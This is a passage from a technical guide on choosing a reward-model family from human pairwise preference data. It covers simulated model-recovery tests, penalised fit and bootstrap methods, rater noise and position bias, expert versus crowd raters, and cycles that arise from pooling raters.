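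Raters who compare chatbot replies have less to gain, since their pay doesn't usually depend on which replies they see. They are more likely to be tempted to save time, for instance if they notice that certain answers lead to shorter replies in the next question. Mixing in queries that don't depend on earlier answers would make such a pattern harder to learn.

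## Rehearsing the design on simulated raters

Mutual information ranks queries, but it doesn't show how often a whole study would select the wrong family. A developer can estimate that before paying any raters by running a model recovery test, which involves simulating raters from a known family and running the planned analysis on their answers.

1. Fix the queries, the number of answers to each, and the rule for declaring a winner.
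2. Pick a family and draw parameter values for it, including a realistic lapse rate.
3. Compute the choice probability for each query, and simulate each answer by tossing a coin with that probability.
4. Fit every family to the simulated answers, starting from several points, and record the winner.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times for each family.
6. Tabulate how often each family wins when each one is true.
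7. Replace the queries that cause confusion, and run everything again.

Three families need 9,000 fits. Retraining a neural reward model that many times would take far too much compute, but the developer can usually freeze the network and refit only the scores of the items in the queries.

If the developer draws item scores in step 2 evenly between −10 and 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts agreement above 95% on nearly three-quarters of pairs. Most real comparisons of chatbot replies don't produce such high agreement, so the recovery rates would come from simulated raters who don't resemble real ones.

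### Reading the confusion table

Suppose the test gives these results for two families, A and B.

| | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Answers simulated from A | 92% | 8% |
| Answers simulated from B | 35% | 65% |

The analysis recovers A much more often than B, so a win for A might seem the more trustworthy result. In fact it is the less trustworthy one. If the two families are equally likely beforehand, the chance that a win is right is

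$$P(B \mid B\text{ wins}) = \frac{0.65}{0.65 + 0.08} = 0.89, \qquad P(A \mid A\text{ wins}) = \frac{0.92}{0.92 + 0.35} = 0.72.$$

More than a quarter of A's wins come from answers that B generated. How often a win is right also depends on the starting odds. If B had only a 20% chance of being true beforehand, a win for B would be right 67% of the time and a win for A would be right 91% of the time.

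Before changing any queries, the developer should look at which datasets simulated from B were wrongly attributed to A. Suppose A is the Bradley–Terry model and B allows cycles. Some raters simulated from B will have only a slight cyclic tendency, and no practical study could tell them from Bradley–Terry raters. Confusing the two does little harm in this case, since both families predict nearly the same answers. If A is still chosen when the cyclic tendency is strong, the problem is the choice of queries. The developer can then compare the fitted predictions of A and B on each query and replace the queries where they agree.

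A few extra questions can make rival theories much easier to tell apart. Navarro and colleagues simulated an experiment on how people combine sight and sound when deciding whether a talker said "ba" or "da". In one theory, the log-odds from the two sources add up. In the other, people average the two sources. The design had 24 participants and 16 stimuli, made by pairing two visual signals with eight sounds. When the averaging theory was true, the additive theory fitted better in 30% of the simulated datasets. Also presenting each of the ten signals alone cut this to 1%, because the theories also differ on how people respond to a single source.

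### Why flexible families win on raw fit

A flexible family can fit both the raters' preferences and the noise in their answers. Pitt and Myung (2002) argue in *When a Good Fit Can Be Bad* that selection should therefore depend on how well a model generalises to new data.

The problem is most obvious when one family contains the other. With three items, for example, the Bradley–Terry model is contained in a looser family that gives each pair its own rate. The looser family can match any three observed rates exactly, so it never fits worse. A developer who picks the family with the higher likelihood will pick the looser one nearly every time, even when Bradley–Terry is true.

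One correction is to subtract a penalty from each family's log-likelihood. For each parameter, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of answers. The table gives approximate recovery rates for both. When the looser family is true, raters prefer A to B 65% of the time, B to C 65% and A to C 70%, as in the earlier example.

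| Rule | Bradley–Terry recovered, 100 answers per pair | Looser family recovered, 100 per pair | Bradley–Terry recovered, 400 per pair | Looser family recovered, 400 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fit | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AIC | 84% | 37% | 84% | 76% |
| BIC | 98% | 9% | 99% | 29% |

With 100 answers per pair, AIC picks the right family about 61% of the time overall and BIC about 54%, which is hardly better than guessing. The developer can fix this by changing the queries or collecting more answers. If the queries use the corrected copy, the original and the very different reply from the spelling example, either penalty recovers the looser family almost every time with just 100 answers per pair.

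Both penalties rely on large samples and assume that every parameter adds equal flexibility. The two theories of speech have ten parameters each, so the penalties cancel and the error rate stays at 30%. Navarro and colleagues also tried a complexity measure that accounts for the form of the equations. It cut the error rate to 3.5% when averaging was true, and raised it to only 0.3% when the other theory was true.

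Even that measure can fail. In another of their examples, one theory of how people sort objects into categories contains a simpler theory as a special case. Selecting by raw fit always favored the larger theory. With the complexity correction, the analysis still misclassified 67% of the simpler theory's datasets, because the correction only moves the threshold by a constant amount and separating these two theories required a curved boundary.

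As in adaptive design, the marginal likelihood scores each family by the average probability that its parameter settings gave to the answers, whereas raw fit uses only the best setting. This averaging corrects for flexibility without a separate penalty.

Suppose seven of ten raters prefer A to B. One family assumes raters are indifferent, which fixes the rate of choosing A at 50%, and the other allows any rate. The best-fitting rate, 70%, makes these answers 2.3 times as probable as indifference does. But the flexible family also includes rates such as 10%, which make the answers very improbable. Averaged evenly over all rates, its likelihood is 0.78 times that of indifference, so the answers favor the simpler family.

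This result depends heavily on the prior. If the developer had good reason to think that A was at least as good as B, and spread the prior evenly between 50% and 100%, the flexible family would win by 1.4 to 1. *Online Simulator-Based Experimental Design for Cognitive Model Selection* (Aushev, Clarte and colleagues, 2023) assumes that experts or earlier studies have supplied sensible priors and that the list of candidate models is known. Its method analyses each person separately, so a developer who pools raters also needs priors on how much raters differ.

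Comparing families on held-out queries requires no prior. The developer fits each family to some of the answers and scores its predictions of the rest, preferably by log-likelihood instead of accuracy. This assumes that the held-out queries resemble the ones that matter later, and that their answers are independent of the training answers. If the same rater answers the same pair in both sets, a family can score well by memorising that rater's opinion. Holding out whole pairs is a stricter test than holding out single answers, but it can't be used on a family with a separate rate for each pair. Holding out any answers also removes data that could have made the fits more precise.

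### The parametric bootstrap

A developer can also use simulation to decide how much better one family must fit the answers to be chosen over the other. In *Assessing model mimicry using the parametric bootstrap*, Wagenmakers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2004) proposed a method that starts from real answers, which could come from a small pilot study. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from those answers, with replacement, and fits both families to it. Each fitted family then generates a set of simulated answers, and the analyst fits both families to each set and records the difference in fit. Repeating this many times gives two distributions of that difference, one for each family that generated the answers. The analyst then fits both families to the real answers and picks the family under which the resulting difference in fit is more likely.

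A single fit gives only one number, with nothing to compare it to. In the triple above, the looser family is always ahead, by an average of 0.5 units of log-likelihood even when Bradley–Terry is true. In simulations from the example's rates, the distributions of the lead under the two families cross at about 0.6 with 100 answers per pair, and at about 1 with 400. A lead of 0.56, typical for those rates at 100 answers per pair, is therefore almost no evidence either way.

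This threshold depends on the queries, which is its main advantage over a fixed penalty. In the spelling example, with 100 answers per pair, it rises to roughly 8, and the analysis recovers both families nearly every time. AIC would still reject a true Bradley–Terry model in about 16% of datasets.

The best source for the simulated parameters is less clear. *Multi-Model Comparison Using the Cross-Fitting Method* (Schultheis and Naidu, 2014) compared cross-fitting, which bases the parameters on the real answers, with a version that ignores those answers and draws parameters from preset ranges. The comparison used three forgetting curves and 54 combinations of noise, sample size and other settings. The version based on real answers rarely beat simply choosing the best-fitting curve and often did worse, while the version with preset ranges consistently did better.

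That comparison may overstate how well the preset ranges work, because Schultheis and Naidu drew the test datasets from the same ranges, which they acknowledge as a possible explanation for the result. A developer won't have that advantage, so a reasonable compromise is to use a pilot study to rule out implausible scores but keep the ranges much wider than the pilot estimates.

Schultheis and Naidu also extended the method to three or more models. They use how well each model fits a dataset as that dataset's coordinates, find the ten simulated datasets closest to the real one, and choose the model that generated most of them. This worked better than a decision tree or a neural network.

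### Landscaping

Landscaping, a method from Navarro and colleagues, records how well each of two models fits the data instead of only the difference between their fits. The analyst generates about 1,000 datasets from one model, fits that model and its rival to each, and plots one fit against the other. The two models fit equally well for points on the diagonal, and the rival fits better for points on its side. The analyst then repeats the process with datasets generated from the rival.

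Simulating data from each model in turn can reveal that one model mimics the other better than the reverse. Navarro and colleagues did this for an experimental design comparing a hyperbolic forgetting curve with a sum of exponentials. When the hyperbola generated the data, it fit better by an average of only 4.5 units of log-likelihood. When the sum of exponentials generated the data, it fit better by an average of 23.5. That experiment could have given strong evidence for the sum of exponentials, but probably not for the hyperbola.

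Landscapes also show how much extra data would help. When the sum of exponentials generated the data, its average lead was 3.9 in a design with 280 observations at each of six delays, and 94.3 in one with 1,728. Going from five delays to 13, with 40 observations at each, raised the lead only from 0.7 to 8.6. Across 25 designs, the average lead correlated strongly with the number of observations per delay (0.85) but hardly at all with the number of delays (−0.09), probably because a delay with few observations is too noisy to rule out either curve. Developers who spread a fixed budget over many pairs may have the same problem.

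The real data can go on the same plot. Navarro and colleagues did this for 77 published datasets and four forgetting curves. For any two curves, at least 70% of the datasets were typical of both, so a slightly better fit meant little. Another 13 datasets were typical of some curves but not others, and ten were unlike anything the four curves produced. The original researchers had accepted the sum of exponentials for some of those ten because it explained over 90% of the variance.

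### Two optimised designs with real participants

Simulations can show that a design works on simulated people. Two studies went on to try optimised designs on real ones.

The first used a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly between options that pay out with unknown probabilities, like slot machines. In *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (2021), Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues searched for the payout probabilities that would best separate three theories of how people choose. Earlier experimenters had mostly used middling probabilities. The best design had one block with probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.6, and another with 1, 1 and 0. In simulations, it identified the true theory considerably more often than the usual designs.

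The extreme values work because they remove luck. If two options always pay, someone who keeps alternating between them must dislike repeating a choice. With random payouts, the same person might just be switching in response to a loss.

In *Designing Optimal Behavioral Experiments Using Machine Learning* (2023), the same team gave 166 people the optimised design and 160 people one of ten ordinary designs. The optimised design generally left less uncertainty about which theory fitted each person, and it also changed which theory fitted the most people.

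| Theory that best fitted the participant | Optimised design | Ordinary designs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a choice that paid, otherwise try a promising alternative | 37% | 36% |
| Usually take the best option so far, with a habit of repeating or avoiding the last choice | 45% | 14% |
| Switch between exploring and exploiting | 18% | 51% |

The ordinary designs may have misclassified many people. But Valentin and colleagues note that people may also change strategy when payouts are reliable, which none of the three theories allows for. Lower uncertainty can't settle which explanation is right, because an analysis can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Valentin and colleagues suggest limiting how extreme a design may be, or using several different designs that all score well. A developer could do this by including some ordinary pairs of replies and checking whether the same family wins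 on them.

Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018), in *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, compared an optimised design with expert judgment. They used a two-player game in which the first player knows which of two states the world is in. That player can stop, which pays both players 1, or let the second player guess the state. The experimenter sets the largest possible payout, between 2 and 6, and the probability of each state.

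Three rounds with five pairs of players can produce about 35 trillion different datasets, so Balietti and colleagues simulated 10,000 for each design they considered. The search took about an hour on a laptop. The selected design had equally likely states and a maximum payout just above 2, at the cheapest end of the range.

They also asked 811 researchers, mainly in economics, which settings would best separate the models, and 55 completed the survey. Their answers varied widely, and most had little confidence in them. The most common choice was equally likely states and a maximum payout of 6, at the most expensive end of the range.

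Balietti and colleagues then ran five designs online, with 14 people in each. The models' likelihoods differed most at payouts of 2 and 3.33, the latter taken from a 1996 experiment. Overall, the best of the three original models was the one in which players follow the game's equilibrium strategy. But at the experts' payout of 6, a model in which players learn from their opponents' past moves did best. These results agree with the simulations, but one small session per design is weak evidence for how the designs rank.

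The team then added a fourth model, in which players repeat actions that have worked well. It beat the other three in all five experiments. Simulations with the original three models could not have revealed this, because every simulated player followed one of them.

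## Crowd workers and experts as sources of diagnostic answers

Real raters skim, misread instructions, remember earlier answers and change their minds, which simulated raters do only if the analyst programs them to. Some of these habits only add noise, but others create the same patterns as a rival family, and in those cases collecting more answers makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### What the tests assume of a rater

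| Assumption | Sign of failure | Family that wrongly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The rater has a stable preference | Answers change more between sessions than within one | Hidden groups; families that allow cycles, if different pairs come from different sessions |
| Repeated answers are independent | Repeats close together agree more than repeats far apart | Hidden groups; the more flexible family, because there are fewer separate judgments than answers |
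| The rater pays equal attention to every query | Some rates near 50% move when raters get more time or information | Families in which some pairs are harder to compare; families that allow cycles |
| Left–right order has no effect | A reply wins more often on one side of the screen | Families that allow cycles, if the sides are fixed |
| The rater understands the task | Raters agree with themselves but not with each other, or follow a cue such as length | Hidden groups, if raters read the task differently; Bradley–Terry, if they all follow the same cue |

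If raters tend to favor the reply on one side, their choices can form a cycle even when they have no real preference among the replies. Suppose three replies are equally good, but raters pick the one on the left 60% of the time. If the developer always shows A to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, raters will appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing the sides at random brings every rate back to 50%. It also works well when the replies differ in quality. If unbiased raters would follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing A over B and B over C 70% of the time, then with random sides the rate for A over C is only about 0.1 percentage points from what the model predicts from the other two rates.

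Raters can't reliably say whether position influenced them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. The effect can be small among trained raters. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected judgments on about 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies, on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The average was −0.003. But opposite biases in individual raters would cancel out in that average, so it is worth checking each rater separately.

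Memory can make identical raters look like two groups. In the earlier example, every rater chooses A 60% of the time, independently on each repeat, so 48% of repeated answers should change. If raters remember and copy their earlier answer half the time, only 24% change. A true-and-error analysis would then estimate that 64% of raters truly prefer A, that the rest truly prefer B, and that 14% of answers are errors.

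Misunderstanding can also favour the Bradley–Terry model. If raters ignore the content and tend to pick the longer reply, a Bradley–Terry model that scores replies only by length may fit their answers perfectly. The developer would then have the right family but a reward that measures length instead of content.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same language model wrote both replies, but it had access to personal information about the user for only one of them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases (68%). This rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one reply much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better.

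Ten people are a small sample. Even if all 75 answers were independent, the true figure could be between about 57% and 79%, and the difference between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. A switch to "about the same" also seems to have counted as a change, which would make the participants look less consistent than they were.

Scientists did much better. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform where researchers compare AI-written answers to questions about the scientific literature. The first 102 raters had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and taken an hour of training. When raters judged the same answers again after at least two weeks, they gave the same verdict 94% of the time, with a low of 91% in healthcare.

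Expertise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The scientists compared answers about the literature from different language models, and such answers can be plainly wrong. The ChatGPT users compared two replies from the same model, often with no error in either.

### The cost of noisy answers

Suppose a rater has a fixed preference on each pair, and each answer independently matches it with probability $q$. Two answers agree if both match the preference or both miss it, so the rate of self-agreement is

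$$s = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad (2q-1)^2 = 2s - 1.$$

Self-agreement of 68% implies $q = 0.8$. If a share $p$ of raters truly prefer A, the share who choose A is then

$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\,p = 0.2 + 0.6\,p.$$

Every contrast between two rates shrinks to 0.6 of its noiseless size. The number of answers needed to detect a contrast is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 2.8 times as many answers as without noise (1/0.36).

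| Raters and pairs | Self-agreement | Implied $q$ | Contrast that remains | Answers needed, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, all pairs | 68.0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| ChatGPT users, "much better" | 73.9% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
| ChatGPT users, "slightly better" | 58.6% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| Scientists, all fields | 94% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| Scientists, healthcare | 91% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.2 |

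The figures for scientists are approximate because they could also vote for a tie or call both answers bad.

These multipliers hold for rates near 50%. Queries with more lopsided rates need a larger increase in answers, as they do with lapses. In the spelling example, ten answers were enough to distinguish a rate of 99% from one of 50%. With $q = 0.8$, the two rates become 79% and 50%, and the same certainty takes about 60 answers. The product-rule test that needed about 700 answers per pair would need about 2,100, even if the developer knew $q$ exactly.

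However, this calculation may count some noise twice. A Bradley–Terry rater who chooses A over B 80% of the time will agree with themselves 68% of the time, and the family's predictions already include that noise. The extra cost arises only if raters make errors beyond it. A few queries with obvious answers would help to settle whether they do. A rater who errs 20% of the time on every query would get one in five of these wrong, while a Bradley–Terry rater would get almost none wrong. The higher self-agreement on strong preferences is weak evidence for Bradley–Terry noise.

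### Preferences that form during the task

Some raters have no preference until someone asks for one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in two public datasets of 0-to-100 ratings. In one, a person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help. In the other, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

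Pairwise answers may be steadier than ratings on a 100-point scale, because someone's ratings can drift without changing which of two replies they think is better. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so screening out careless raters won't remove them all.

Raters may not notice when someone changes their answer. Wu had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies and explain half of their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page showed workers the reply they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. Workers objected in only 9% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen an answer that said the Morning Star was the planet Venus. When told they had chosen the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

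I would be wrong to read this as proof that the original choices were random.

The swap came after the choice, and participants who noticed may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button. Still, the result suggests that written explanations are poor evidence that a rater had reasons. Explanations may also distort later answers. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people who had accepted a swapped choice between two faces carried the false preference into later choices. Diagnostic repeats are therefore safer without a request for explanations.

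Held-out accuracy is a poor way to detect any of this. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of a reward model's training answers, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

A rate near 50% can mean that two replies are about equally good. It can also mean that one is much better in a way that raters missed, such as a correct drug dose in an otherwise identical medical answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases by writing the log-odds of choosing A over B as

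$$\ell_{AB} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,\Delta_{AB}.$$

Here $\Delta_{AB}$ is the difference in value the rater would find after careful thought, and $\beta_{AB} \ge 0$ measures the rater's attention to the pair. The default, $\eta_{AB}$, covers everything that sways the rater without careful thought, such as length or position. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with no defaults and equal attention to every pair.

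If attention is zero, the answer depends only on the default, and no number of answers will reveal anything about the considered judgment. If the default is also zero, each answer is a coin flip, so uncertainty sampling would keep choosing that query.

Low attention is nearly as bad, because the information in each answer falls with the square of $\beta$. If $\Delta$ is 1, raters at full attention ($\beta = 1$) choose the better reply 73% of the time, and the majority of 11 answers is right about 95% of the time. At $\beta = 0.2$, they choose it 55% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 270 answers to be as reliable.

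Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, raters who thought carefully would rank A above B and B above C, but C's flaws are much easier to see next to B than next to A. At one setting, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, so the majority is correct on every pair. But when all pairs have the same number of answers, the Bradley–Terry model ranks items by their total wins. B's win rates add up to 1.28 and A's to 1.20, so the model puts B first.

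Without defaults, this is Si's comparison-difficulty model with a logistic curve and difficulty $1/\beta$, so it can't produce a majority cycle. Adding defaults lets it produce any choice rates, because for any values and levels of attention, the analyst can set $\eta_{AB} = \ell_{AB} - \beta_{AB}\Delta_{AB}$ and match the data exactly. Choices alone therefore can't separate value, attention and default.

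A developer who suspects a hidden difference between two replies should therefore vary how carefully raters look. Half of the raters could see the pair as usual, while the other half get more time or a link to a reliable source. If the replies are close, the rate should stay near 50% in both groups. If it moves away from 50% for the second group, raters were missing a difference under the usual procedure. Pointing raters to the relevant sentence would have a larger effect, but it would also tell them what to care about.

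Real votes provide some evidence of the predicted pattern. Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous language models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the weighted variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was true. Fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%. The excess was largest for coding questions, which take a lot of work to check. But pooling votes from many users and prompts, as this analysis did, can create cycles by itself, so the result doesn't show that attention is the cause.

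The misfit is also tiny. After a correction for sampling noise, the best Bradley–Terry model loses about 0.0013 bits per vote relative to a rival that predicts every rate exactly. Even with such a rival, it would take about 3,300 votes, on average, to reach odds of 19 to 1 against the Bradley–Terry model.

### Quality checks and their side effects

Hidden repeats of a question measure the noise in raters' answers, but discarding the raters who contradict themselves can create groups that don't exist. Suppose every rater finds A and B equally good and answers at random. About half will give the same answer twice. If the developer keeps only those raters, about half of them will have chosen A both times and the rest B both times, as two opposed groups would. Developers can avoid this by screening raters on one set of pairs and testing the reward-model families on another.

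Filtering raters by consistency can still introduce bias, because consistent raters may have different preferences from the rest. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Part of this difference may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Filters can also remove most of a sample. Knox and colleagues kept 50 of 143 subjects in one experiment. It is sensible to run the analysis with and without the excluded raters to check whether the same reward-model family wins.

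Swapping the sides on half of the repeats separates position effects from other errors. A rater who always picks the left-hand reply will choose the same reply each time the order stays the same and switch replies each time it changes. Randomizing the sides turns such a rater's answers into coin flips, which still distort the product rule just as other lapses do. The developer can record the side and include its effect in every family.

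Obvious-answer checks can be used to estimate the lapse rate, but they are an unreliable way to decide whom to exclude. Suppose a tenth of an ordinary rater's answers are coin flips, so they get 5% of obvious queries wrong. A rule that excludes anyone who fails any of five checks will remove 23% of such raters, and 3% of those who guess every time will still pass. Allowing one mistake removes only 2% of ordinary raters but lets 19% of the guessers through. Checks may also make raters read more carefully than the people who supply the training data, in which case the developer will underestimate lapses in that data.

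A "can't tell" option lets raters avoid guessing. People use it at very different rates. Ties made up 8% of votes on SciArena, 18% of the judgments that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept, and 31% of the Chatbot Arena votes before Xing excluded the ties.

How the developer handles "can't tell" answers can matter almost as much as the choice of curve. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and, if forced to choose, would prefer A to B and B to C 70% of the time. When allowed, they answer "can't tell" if the difference feels small, which happens on about 25% of those queries and 16% of the A–C queries. If the developer drops these ties, the first two rates rise to 74.7%, from which the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters will prefer A to C 89.7% of the time. The actual rate, also without ties, is 89.1%. This error of 0.6 points is nearly as large as the difference between the Bradley–Terry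 and Thurstone predictions at 70%. If the developer instead counts each tie as half a vote for each side, the prediction is 0.3 points too low. It is better to give each family its own rule for ties and fit all three answers.

Dropping weak preferences is a problem when comparing reward-model families, because it selects data by the answers that the families are supposed to explain. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments through its quality filters, then tested its reward model on only the "much better" pairs. Testing on clear pairs alone may be reasonable when the goal is to predict clear preferences.

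### When experts help

Experts help most when raters need knowledge to see the difference between two replies. On SciArena, researchers favoured answers whose citations supported the claims and marked down those with irrelevant or contradictory citations. Zhao and colleagues contrast this with Search Arena, a similar website for the general public, where irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances almost as much as supporting ones. Length also had less than half as much influence on SciArena as on Search Arena. The two sites differ in their questions and formatting, so expertise may not be the only cause, but these differences in voting are what one would expect if experts pay more attention to content and rely less on defaults.

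Crowd workers also did worse on a classification task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used written rules to classify texts from 14 political science studies. The three coders, all PhD students, agreed with one another more closely than 165 crowd workers agreed with them. The students had also prepared the rules, which probably gave them an advantage. The crowd workers disagreed most about the texts that divided the students, so the texts and the rules caused some of the disagreement. When the team rewrote the rules for one study, the students' agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Improving the instructions may therefore be cheaper than hiring better raters.

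Experts agree more on some questions in their field than on others. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts and a pool of crowd workers rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 questions. The experts were more reliable than the crowd overall, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58. (Kappa is another measure of agreement beyond chance, and the weighted form penalises large disagreements more.) But their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across the questions. It was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, which anyone can point to in the text, and 0.29 on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports a similar spread in agreement between two clinically trained experts, from 0.80 on how far a reply soothes the user to 0.40 on how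 far it endorses the user's view.

Doctors often disagree too. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians compared answers from medical AI systems, and all six made the same choice on only four of 18 shared pairs. Ignoring ties, we would expect about that much agreement if each physician matched a common preference 78% of the time. They spent about 45 seconds on each comparison, so haste may explain some of the disagreement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether clinical choices promoted, violated or were neutral toward values. Any two of them agreed 59% of the time on average, so doctors weigh values differently despite their medical training.

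A single rating can be too unreliable to be of much use. In *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, the reliability of one clinician's rating was 0.109, and averaging five clinicians raised it to 0.379. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 33 clinicians. Most ratings of medical correctness were favourable, so there was little variation to agree on. When the same clinicians ranked four sources of answers, they put Google Search last 57% of the time, against the 25% expected by chance, so comparisons may have captured differences that the ratings missed.

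High published agreement can partly reflect how answers were filtered. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their raters, including 0.894 for science and mathematics and 0.897 for code, where raters needed a relevant degree or work experience. Agreement was 0.896 on general questions, which had no such requirement. But they collected three to five answers per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart. Selecting answers this way can produce agreement by chance, just as at least three results will always match if five people each toss a coin. The effect is weaker on their six-level scale, but the figures are still limited evidence of how often two specialists agree before filtering.

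Training can make experts much more consistent. In *SciEval* (2026), two science education researchers agreed on 60.6% of their ratings of school lessons. After two meetings to resolve their differences, they rated the same 29 lessons again and agreed on 89.7%. They later reached 95% on the full set of 221 lessons, so they hadn't just memorised the first batch. But this kind of training is risky in a test between families, because teaching raters to weigh accuracy and tone in fixed proportions would make a single-score family fit their choices even if it wouldn't have fit them before the training.

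Self-agreement and agreement between raters measure different things, and it helps to have both. SciArena's experts agreed with themselves 94% of the time but with each other only 82% of the time. If all the answers were two-way choices, these rates would mean that two experts had opposite preferences on about one pair in seven. Repeating the question won't reduce that disagreement, and a reward-model family that gives all raters the same scores can't represent it.

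Cost may decide whether to ask crowd workers or experts. By the noise calculation alone, an answer from a rater with 94% self-agreement is worth about 2.4 answers from one with 68%. The physicians in *MedSonor* earned 1,000 yuan for an hour and a half, an hourly rate roughly seven times the 14 dollars that *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* paid. At those prices, crowd workers are the better buy for differences they can see, but their answers are of no use for differences they can't.

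The developer also has to consider who will supply the training data. A reward-model family that describes experts' preferences may not describe those of crowd workers, who might rely more on length or confident wording. If crowd workers will label the training pairs, they should also answer most of the diagnostic queries. A small sample of experts can judge the same pairs to show where the crowd misses something.

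## One rater or many: cycles that come from pooling

A group of raters can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even if every member has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. A cycle in pooled answers may therefore come from the mix of raters.

Suppose a third of raters rank three replies in the order ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, and nobody makes mistakes.

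| Group | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | A |
| BCA | B | B | C |
| CAB | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, by two to one | B, by two to one | C, by two to one |

Weak stochastic transitivity fails, yet each reply wins exactly half of its comparisons. If every pair gets the same number of answers, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score and so predicts 50% on every pair, even though each rater's answers are perfectly predictable. This is typical of pooled training. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a language model trained directly on such preferences follows the Borda count, an item's average win rate.

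A single rater with cyclic preferences would also lead to equal scores. When the cycle comes from pooling three groups, the developer can fit a separate reward model to each group, but that wouldn't help with a single rater, because no set of scores can represent cyclic preferences.

Pooling can mislead even without a cycle. If 70% of raters put A one point ahead and 30% put B four points ahead, B has the higher average score by half a point. But A wins 51.7% of the pooled comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks A first. The strength of the minority's preference has little effect because the most a rater can do is pick B nearly every time. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same distortion, in which weak preferences get too much influence and strong ones too little. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that anonymous preferences, where the analyst can't tell which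 answers came from the same rater, do not determine the average reward, so no fitting method can correct the distortion from such data.

### The triangle inequality

Pooling consistent raters can produce only fairly weak cycles. Any mixture of rankings has to satisfy the triangle inequality:

$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) - P(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

For a single ranking, each of these terms is 0 or 1. The left side could exceed 1 only if the ranking put A above B and B above C but not A above C, which no ranking does. For a mixture, the left side is an average over rankings, so it can't exceed 1 either. The inequality also holds for every relabelling of the three items.

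The three groups meet the limit exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A single rater who prefers A to B and B to C 80% of the time, but A to C only 20% of the time, gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4. No mixture of rankings could produce those answers, so changing moods can't explain them. The inequality can also fail without a cycle, as in one of Si's examples, where the three rates are 90%, 90% and 60%, which gives 1.2.

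All this assumes that the same mix of raters answers every pair. If the ABC raters got all the A–B questions, the BCA raters all the B–C questions and the CAB raters all the C–A questions, the answers would all be A over B, B over C and C over A, and the left side would be 2. The developer should therefore assign pairs to raters at random.

Passing the test is weak evidence that raters are consistent. A rater who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A contributes 2 to the left side, while a consistent rater contributes 0 or 1. If the consistent raters are spread evenly over the six possible rankings, a third of all raters could have that cycle without pushing the average above 1. Opposite cycles also offset each other, as in Birnbaum's example of someone who switches between a cycle and its reverse.

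### Why pairwise answers hide rater types

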